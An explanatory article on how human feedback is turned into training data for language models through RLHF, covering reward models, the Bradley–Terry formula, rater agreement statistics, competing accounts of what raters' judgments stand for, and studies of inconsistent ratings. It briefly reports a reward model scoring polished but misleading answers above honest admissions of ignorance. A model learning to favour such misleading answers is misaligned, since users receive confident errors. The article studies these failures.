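# When human feedback is valid training data for AI systems

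## How human judgments become training data

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, and the developer has little control over whether its answers are accurate, polite or safe. Nobody has written down a formula for a good answer, so developers rely on people's judgments. People compare two answers, rate one, correct a mistake, or reject a recommendation while using a system at work, and the developer turns these judgments into training data.

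*Human feedback* means any human judgment or action that a developer uses to train an AI system, and the *rater* is the person who supplies it. The best-known way to use it is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how highly people would score an output, and then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. One of the main intuitions behind RLHF, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the later stages of training, developers now also use tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and use other AI models as judges. Human judgments matter most for tasks that no program can check.

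This process works only if each judgment is interpreted correctly in training. A click on the left-hand answer is treated as a judgment that the left-hand answer is better. Whether that interpretation is right depends on who clicked, what they could see, and what they were instructed to do.

### From the rater's screen to a changed model

Suppose a rater compares two answers from the model in training to the question of whether someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can also take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer *a* is two sentences long and advises against it because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Answer *b* is longer and kinder in tone, and says an occasional tablet is harmless. The rater picks *a*.

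The screen may have let the rater show how strongly they preferred one answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. In that work, as in others, the developers then reduced the rating to a binary signal. They kept a *preference pair*, which consists of one prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output the rater preferred. The pair does not include the rater's reason. This rater may have known about the bleeding risk, or may just like short answers. The preferred output is also not necessarily correct, since both outputs can be wrong.

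Developers then train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Training adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones, using whatever features of the text separate the two groups. This step used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work.

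In the last step, the language model generates answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the algorithm can change the model to raise the score. The reward model scores text that no person has read, so the judgment about warfarin can affect an answer about another drug or an unrelated subject. Scoring without raters makes the method affordable, but it also means that a mistake in one kind of judgment can spread well beyond the cases in which raters made it.

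Some developers leave out the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The pairs are the same, so any doubts about the people who produced them still apply.

### Who the raters are and what they give

Paid annotators supplied most of the early data. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that almost all recent work relied on crowdworkers hired through marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork or through data companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI. By writing the instructions, the developer decides much of what the judgments will contain, including whether raters should report their own taste or apply someone else's standard. Paid annotation continues. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' published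 policies, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on workers from "data work platforms" who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Developers hire experts for specialised work. In a project known internally as Marlin, about 1,000 software engineers have been comparing code from two models to improve Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to Business Insider's reporting as retold in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026). The engineers write a prompt, choose the output they prefer and judge whether it was as detailed as the prompt required. Two contractors said the pay was $280 a task, and a task usually takes about an hour.

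Users of a finished product also give feedback, often without thinking of it as work, when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies that a chatbot shows side by side. Depending on the application, a company may train on this feedback or only use it to compare models. Anthropic (2026) states in the model reports on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and data that users have explicitly permitted for training.

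Judgments also come from people who supervise an AI system as part of their job, such as a doctor who declines a suggested dose or a programmer who accepts a proposed code change. An *override* is a responsible person's decision to reject or change an AI system's recommendation. Unlike an annotator's click, an override has consequences for somebody and is not made to produce data.

Feedback also varies in form. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts it along nine dimensions, including the person's intention, if any (to evaluate, instruct or describe), whether the feedback concerns one output or a relation between several, and whether the person volunteered it or answered a request. The table applies these distinctions to the common types of feedback.

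| Type of feedback | What the person does | How it comes about | What training can draw from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two or more outputs | On request | Which output should score higher, not whether either is good |
| Rating | Scores one output, for example from 1 to 5 | Usually on request | A level of quality, if raters use the scale alike |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of one output | Usually volunteered | A direction, from people who chose to react |
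| Correction or edit | Turns the output into a better one | Either | The new version beats the old one |
| Demonstration | Does the task from scratch | Usually on request | An example to imitate |
| Rule or comment | States in words what the system should do | Either | A constraint on many outputs at once |
| Approval or override | Accepts, rejects or changes a recommendation | In the course of work | Whether this person would act on the recommendation in this case |
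| Behavioural trace | Rephrases the question, closes the page, frowns | Unintended | Nothing directly; the developer first has to interpret it |

Types of feedback differ in who selects the outputs to be judged. Developers choose what annotators see, so they know how the sample was selected. Users who volunteer a thumbs-down choose which responses to rate, and Metz and colleagues note that volunteered reactions probably mark unusually good or bad responses. Silence is even harder to interpret, because where people can object at any time, a developer may read the absence of an objection as agreement and count people who never looked at the output as having agreed.

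### The formula that links a choice to a score

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons. With a parameter for the rater's consistency, it reads

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(β[r(*a*) − r(*b*)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(*a*) and r(*b*) are the underlying scores of the two outputs, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the difference between the scores. If the outputs are equally good, the probability is 50%, and the larger the difference, the more often the better one is chosen.

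β stands for how consistently the rater's choices follow the scores. Take a gap of 1 in favour of *a*. With β = 1 the rater prefers *a* with probability σ(1), or 73%. With β = 0.2 the figure is σ(0.2), or 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. At the extremes, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) sets out, β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random and an infinite β someone who always takes the best option. (Writers on RLHF also use the letter β for the weight of the penalty on moving away from the starting model, which has nothing to do with the rater.)

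In training, the developer knows the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the negative log of the probability that the formula gives the rater's choice when β is 1. If the reward model starts by scoring the two warfarin answers equally, the loss is 0.69, and the adjustment raises the score of *a* relative to *b*. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the answer the rater rejected: 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 when *a* already leads by 1, and 0.73 when *a* trails by 1. The judgments that the reward model had rated least probable therefore change it most, whether the rater noticed something or made a mistake.

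If every rater is equally consistent, β can be left at 1, because the formula uses only the product of β and the score gap. Halving one and doubling the other changes no prediction. A 55% preference may therefore come from careful raters comparing two nearly equal answers or from careless raters comparing two clearly different ones. Telling these cases apart takes outside knowledge. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows how to calculate β when we already know which of two items is worse and the quality gap d between them. If a rater picks the worse item with probability P, then β = ln(1/P − 1) / d. With a gap of 1, a rater who errs 27% of the time has a β of about 1, and one who errs 45% of the time has a β of about 0.2.

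### Random errors and shared errors

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in this pipeline: the rater has a preference about the outputs, the task captures that preference, and aggregating many judgments recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Each assumption can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A rater may answer without having an opinion, or may have one that the interface distorts. They argue that the case for aggregation is strongest when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Under those conditions, disagreement is mostly random error.

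Using more raters can reduce the effect of random error. Suppose raters judge the two warfarin answers independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the right one. The majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98% of the time, because random mistakes largely cancel out.

Suppose instead that 60% of people follow the same misleading cue and prefer the longer and kinder answer, whatever it advises, while the other 40% pick the safe one. By the same arithmetic, adding raters from this pool makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority is wrong 75% of the time with 11 raters, about 98% of the time with 101, and practically always with 1,001.

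Even without a majority vote, a reward model learns to score the answer that most raters favour higher. If 60% of the judgments on a pair favour *b*, the best-fitting scores put *b* ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More data makes that estimate more precise but does not move it toward the truth. Reinforcement learning then widens the raters' 60–40 split. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, and the penalty on moving away from it has a weight of 0.2, the policy that best satisfies the training objective gives *b* about 88% of the time.

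No single value of β can correct for a rater who leans toward the worse output, because for every β above zero the formula has the better output winning more than half of the comparisons. When the model is fitted to that rater's choices, it therefore ranks the worse output as the better one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) lists this among the limits of its own approach, since a model of choice with a constant β leaves out systematic bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each comparison its own β and lowering it when another language model flags the chosen answer as possibly biased. This gives suspect judgments less weight, which is useful as far as the detector can recognise the bias, but it does not tell the developer what an unbiased rater would have said.

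### Validity, reliability and agreement

The warfarin example shows the difference between what measurement specialists call reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which a judgment recurs when the same rater or a different one sees the item again. *Validity* is the degree to which a judgment supports the conclusion that training draws from it. Raters who always prefer the longer answer are perfectly reliable, but their preferences are not valid judgments of medical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a rater consistently interprets "helpful" as "informative", although the developer may have meant "emotionally supportive". Repeating the question would not reveal any mismatch.

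Whether feedback is valid depends on what it is used for. The long-answer raters' judgments could be excellent evidence about which answers people enjoy reading. A *boundary condition* is a circumstance that must hold for a kind of feedback to be valid for its purpose. For example, a comparison might be good evidence of accuracy if the rater knows the subject, and no evidence otherwise.

Researchers usually report reliability between raters with one of three statistics.

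- **Cohen's kappa** measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two raters who agree on 80% of items, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of raters, gaps in the data, and categories as well as ordered or numerical scales.
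- **The intraclass correlation coefficient** applies to numerical ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in them comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters and other error.

All three compare judgments with other judgments, so none can detect a mistake that the raters share. If every rater in the warfarin example followed the same cue, kappa could reach 1 while the safe answer lost every comparison. Detecting a shared mistake requires an *outcome check*, which compares the judgments with what later happened, using data that did not come from those judgments.

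## What a human judgment is supposed to stand for

Many of the questions that raters answer have no outcome to check the answers against. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to go five days without food, the chatbot explains how and adds some warnings, and 60 out of 100 raters call the reply harmful. The developer could take this to mean that the reply breaks company policy, that people who follow it will get hurt, that most of the public disapproves of it, or that representatives of the public have voted to forbid it. The same ratings could be good evidence for one of these conclusions but not for another. Before anyone can assess whether the judgments are valid, the developer has to name their *target*, which is what they are supposed to measure or settle.

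According to Coyne (2026), developers seldom state explicitly what a human judgment is supposed to stand for. Coyne's philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the *extension* model, designers can't read every output, so they hire raters to answer as the designers would. If the designers read the fasting reply and find it acceptable, the 60 raters were wrong, and the designers have no reason to reconsider.

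In the *evidence* model, they do have a reason, because the raters may know something the designers don't. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether five days without food is dangerous for the people likely to ask, or about what a community believes or values, such as whether most people would find the reply irresponsible. A rater can provide evidence about a community by judging other people's opinions well, or just by being part of a representative sample, like a respondent in a poll.

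In the *authority* model, the raters' decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Evidence gives designers a reason to believe that a reply is harmful, but they still have to decide what to do about it. A decision by people with authority is itself a reason to change the system, even for a designer who thinks the decision is mistaken, much as a town council's vote binds the residents who opposed it. Coyne suggests that, to have this authority, the raters must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company must have agreed to give them the power.

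### What each target requires

The table applies these distinctions to the fasting reply, mostly following Coyne.

| What the judgment stands for | Whom to select | How to word the question | How to check the answers | What 60 votes out of 100 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment (extension) | People who answer as the designers would | Does this reply break our policy on diet advice? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Probably a violation, and the other 40 made a mistake |
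| A fact (evidence) | People who know the subject | Given what you know, could this reply injure someone? | Agreement between raters, then an outcome check | Probably dangerous, if the raters judge independently and better than chance |
| A community's views (evidence) | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this reply irresponsible? | Compare them with a separate survey of the same community | About 60% of the community objects |
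| The public's decision (authority) | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to give this reply? | Check that the selection was fair and that the developer followed the result | The system may not give the reply, if majority rule is fair here |

For a community's views and the public's decision, Coyne names only the checks to avoid, which are agreement between raters and answer keys written by the designers. The survey and the review of the selection process would fit the same reasoning. The wording in the third row suits raters who are good judges of opinion. A developer polling a sample should instead ask each person for their own reaction, since otherwise they may all guess at the same majority view.

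By itself, the instruction "mark harmful replies" fits every row of the table, so the rater has to guess which question the developer is asking.

### When agreement is the wrong test

High agreement among raters can hide a mistake they all share, and for some targets it isn't desirable. If the target is company policy or a medical fact, there is one right answer, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or that the instructions were unclear. But when raters are meant to represent public opinion, a divided sample may accurately reflect a divided public, and a developer who drops the dissenters is falsifying the data.

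*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which instructions alone greatly changed how much annotators agreed. Three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group was asked whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and their Fleiss' kappa (a kappa for more than two raters) was 0.20. The second group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and their kappa was 0.78. The third group was asked the same question as the second but given only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15. The posts they disagreed about did not differ systematically from those the first group disagreed about. Apparently people fall back on their own views when the instructions leave room for them.

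The agreement of 0.78 shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well. If the aim was to find out what people think, agreement of 0.20 doesn't mean the data are bad. But a developer can't assume that low agreement reflects real differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues concede that without a correct answer, it is hard to tell a difference in belief from a careless click. Even disagreement among psychiatrists could come from either belief or carelessness.

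*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) calls the risk that developers suppress disagreement without justification "perspectival homogenization." On Coyne's account, whether suppressing disagreement is justified depends on what the ratings are meant to represent. A company may overrule dissenting raters when it is applying its own policy, but not when it says it is measuring public opinion.

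### OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters in 2022

Two early projects handled their raters in nearly opposite ways. For InstructGPT, researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also had to write good answers to sensitive prompts and say for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about unclear cases in a shared chat room.

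Coyne classifies this as extension and quotes Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who say they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But they also list the preferences of the labelers and of the customers whose prompts the labelers were judging. They also asked labelers to infer what the customer had wanted, which is a question of fact about another person. The extension model fits how OpenAI selected its labelers better than it fits the work the labelers did.

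OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers without giving them the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. So selecting people partly for agreement with researchers did not produce a team that agreed more among themselves. Extension requires labelers to agree with the researchers on the actual training data, which neither number measures.

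The team first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. They also had labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then reverse that order in the final evaluations. The same labeler could therefore have preferred the fasting reply in training and rejected it in evaluation without changing their mind.

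Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They chose workers by the quality of their conversations with the model, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne reads this approach as the evidence model.

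It isn't clear what the crowdworkers' choices were evidence of. When Bai and colleagues later compared them with researchers' choices, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. That would be a failure if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' judgment. The data also look weak as evidence about facts, since the team did not expect much fact-checking and found that workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The group was also a small and narrow sample of public opinion. Roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data when the team made its selection. All of the workers were based in the United States, 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the survey quotes only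 general statements from Anthropic that data work platforms engage and manage the workers.

The data were still useful, because a reward model trained on them picked the better answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But Anthropic's researchers wrote those comparisons, so the score measures how closely a model trained on the crowd's judgments agreed with the researchers' own. In each of its few confident mistakes, the model scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

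### Pipelines that work against themselves

Coyne describes three ways a developer can go wrong by confusing the models. One is *self-defeat*, where one part of the process undermines another. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards but dismisses raters who disagree with the staff gets neither the community's judgment nor a faithful copy of the staff's. Coyne finds minor cases in both 2022 projects. OpenAI selected for agreement with researchers but also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which treats them as having knowledge of their own. The Anthropic example is less convincing. Coyne objects to a Slack channel for discussing hard cases because it would have mixed the researchers' judgments with the workers', but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

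*Fragmentation* happens when unclear instructions lead raters to judge different things, so the dataset mixes personal opinions, guesses about company policy and estimates of what other people think. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The full instructions are better than this suggests, since they define each word with examples and explain how to trade one off against another. But in borderline cases, where the definitions don't settle the choice, labelers have to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a matter of personal preference.

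*Misattribution* means that the developer's public account doesn't match the process. Suppose a company hires raters who think like its staff and then announces that the public found the fasting reply acceptable. If someone gets hurt, the public appears to share the blame, although the company kept control of the decision. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Ouyang and colleagues avoided this in OpenAI's paper. They wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and did not claim that this was the right group.

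Some of the models can be combined. Extension and authority can't, because a company that picks raters for agreeing with it, and overrules them when they don't, isn't bound by their judgments. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since the designers' opinion and the truth are different standards. The exception is a designer who wants the system to follow the medical facts. That designer should hire people who know medicine, whether or not they think like the designer. This exception may cover many real cases, since the developer normally decides whether a question calls for experts or a survey.

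Evidence and authority are the easiest roles for a human judgment to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. A rater may still feel torn between reporting the truth and speaking for a group.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

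Since different questions have different targets, Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality the developer wants to train. Designers can decide the chatbot's tone, because it is their product. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether a drug dose is correct. A community sample should judge whether reproducing the offensive words in a popular song is offensive. Representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won a disputed election or declines to answer, even though the question has a factual answer. Developers would split "harmful" into several of these questions, each with its own raters.

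Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, while a model trained on both learned both. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) separated the two further by having people judge helpfulness and a language model judge harmlessness using written principles.

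Coyne's paper appeared in June 2026, and nobody seems to have published a response yet. The most relevant evidence on whether a judgment can be split is older. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. They used 2,000 images or texts for each setting, and 20 crowdworkers judged each item under each of two conditions. In the first, workers said whether certain features were present, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, without seeing any rule. In the second, they saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The rules depended only on those features, so the two methods should have given the same result.

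The answers about features implied more violations than workers found when they judged directly whether the rule was violated. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. It remained when the workers answering about features were told what the features were for. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody. Models trained on the feature answers predicted direct judgments of violation less accurately, and the loss was as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise.

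This is a reason against asking raters only for facts and computing the verdict from their answers, though not against having them rate tone and accuracy separately. If a developer asked raters only whether a reply describes a fast of more than three days, and then applied a rule against such replies, the resulting system would probably be stricter than the raters would have wanted.

### Who weighs the parts

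Even if the parts come from different raters, the developer has to combine them. At present the raters do much of the combining without saying so. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe a tired user who has trouble concentrating. An accurate reply lists possible illnesses, a cautious one recommends seeing a doctor, and a reassuring one tells the user to relax. The data record which reply a rater picks but not the priority behind the choice.

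They tried to recover those priorities from existing data. They took 21 principles from an earlier project that asked the public for rules, and had GPT-4o judge which of two replies each principle favoured. At least two principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. For those pairs, they counted how often raters sided with each principle and gave each principle a weight *w*, so that raters choose principle *c* over *c′* with probability σ(w_c − w_c′). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of answers.

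Buyl and colleagues also looked at pairs where at least one principle favored one reply and none favored the other. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, raters chose the reply that no principle favored in 28.9% of these pairs, and the paper counts those choices as arbitrary. That seems too harsh on the raters, because Anthropic had told them to use their own intuitions, not these principles, and Buyl and colleagues used a language model to determine which reply each principle favored.

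Giving raters the principles in advance would help, but someone would still have to interpret them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws on the same results to argue that the principles a developer writes down can differ significantly from the ones raters enforce. Even a rater who only wants to extend the designers' judgment has to decide what the designers meant.

Coyne has two replies to the question of who should set the weights. The first is that any process that ends in a single reward already contains weights, so separate pipelines don't create the problem. This is right, and separate pipelines have the advantage that the developer must choose the weights openly. The second reply is that designers, evidence or the public could settle the weights, just as they settle the parts. But then somebody has to choose among those three, and in practice it will be the developer. Coyne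 sees some merit in that, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and is clearly responsible for any harm if it makes the decision. The worry is that a few designers would be deciding for everybody.

### Whether a paid rater can have authority

Coyne compares raters to legislators, even though they are contractors who work from a company's instructions and the company can drop them. The authority Coyne has in mind is only the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons, whether or not they agree. When raters compare outputs for harmfulness in a hard case where the question is open, Coyne thinks it more accurate to say that they are deciding the answer than that they are reporting a belief. They can have this authority while depending on the company, because organisations can create roles with power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent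 agencies.

The comparison with agencies shows that such a role is possible, but ordinary annotation work lacks the legal protection that an independent agency normally has against the government that created it. Coyne admits that companies seldom explicitly agree to be bound. One of Coyne's examples of the authority model is jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge an item. The person using the system chooses which groups sit on the "jury", and in what proportion, which gives that person considerable control over the verdict.

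Collecting representative judgments is also expensive. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, and of the 19 who answered a survey, about half identified as Southeast Asian and three quarters were under 35. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to one contractor each, so the dataset seldom shows where contractors would have disagreed. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion accurately takes dozens if not hundreds of annotators per item, and mention a study that used 641 people for 15 texts. At that rate, InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts would have needed well over a million judgments.

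The right mix of raters also depends on what their judgments are supposed to stand for. A sample meant to represent a community's views should match the community's proportions. For facts about harm, Coyne argues that variety matters more, because people in a particular situation may foresee harms that others miss, even if there are few such people. Demographic labels are a crude way to find them. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes a trial in which crowdworkers reflected on how their position and experience affected their judgments. Their answers included doubts and changes of perspective that a demographic form would not have captured, though some of the work was emotionally demanding.

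Authority is more practical to obtain for a few important rules than for thousands of individual replies. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, roughly speaking, members of the public supplied the principles and a language model applied them. A representative panel could similarly decide whether chatbots should explain long fasts at all. Raters would then apply the panel's judgment, rather than the company's, to particular replies, and the developer could check their answers against the panel's.

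## Whether raters hold a stable judgment

A rating can stand for company policy, a fact or public opinion only if the rater has a judgment to give. Raters usually have to answer every item, and a click looks the same in the data whether or not the rater had a firm view. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied this problem for sixty years. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this research to argue that developers should check whether annotations are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

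### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have answered more or less at random. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick later suggested that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "don't know" as an option can greatly change a survey's results, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an "unsure" button and not penalising them for using it.

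Sometimes people form an opinion only when somebody asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this "the construction of preference". In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people may choose A over B but give B the higher number on a scale. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing concerns a similar effect. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% mortality rate. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

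A constructed preference can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer may reasonably train on it. Training on it becomes a problem when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as wording or position on the screen.

Raters can also hold firm opinions but answer different questions, for example when they disagree about what "helpful" means. Averaging their answers then mixes measurements of different things.

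### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two public datasets. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains ratings by 1,500 people who talked with chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects. They rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

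Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, which should match. They measured similarity with a language model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They paired prompts whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the score differences within raters. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

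Both figures include many differences that are not errors. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, the rater had seen two different replies, nearly always to the same prompt, and raters are supposed to distinguish better replies from worse ones. The total is also uncertain, because an appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The larger count may consist mostly of different models' replies to the same prompt, since PRISM participants rated up to four of these at a time.

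The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues built the dataset by asking a language model for 11 versions of each seed prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, so two prompts may resemble each other because one is a more harmful version of the other. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps on pupils. Raters scored the second 23 points higher on average, as one would expect. Across these four pairs, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences were in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues had predicted.

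Their stricter count, which leaves those out, contains 78 cases (11.6%). In 47 of them, a rater's scores differed by more than 30 points on prompts the researchers considered equivalent. In the other 31, a rater scored the milder prompt as clearly more harmful. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But one researcher alone decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed. The raters' average scores for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which may sound less sinister.

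A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability. The average scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. If the wording affected these raters, it did so in opposite directions, so the effects would largely cancel in an average over 100 people but remain in any single rating.

### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

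In a set of 44 PRISM pairs, one person rated the same model's identical reply to the same prompt and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. These pairs are the closest thing in this data to a true repeat test. One rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 by hand, considering the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether the reply could be judged in conflicting ways, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting. Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive. Four were measurement artifacts, where the rater seemed to misread the reply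 or the task. One was a real but unsettled opinion about an AI agreeing with a political statement.

The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed. They don't report how many identical replies received similar scores, so, as they acknowledge, the figure can't show how common non-attitudes are. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers also count as evidence for their categories. But their test for a non-attitude was whether the content gave any plausible basis for a preference, which largely guaranteed this result.

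Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model at once, according to the follow-up study *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two identical replies could have appeared side by side, and scoring them differently would suggest confusion about the screen more than a change of opinion. In the first turn, a greeting's score may have depended on the other greetings next to it.

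### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset. Most raters averaged below 1, so their judgments had some structure. Age, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, so a developer couldn't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

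This ratio can penalise careful raters. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm has a ratio of 0. A rater who gives 20 to a question about prevention and 90 to a request for methods has a higher ratio, but may have thought harder about how the prompts differ.

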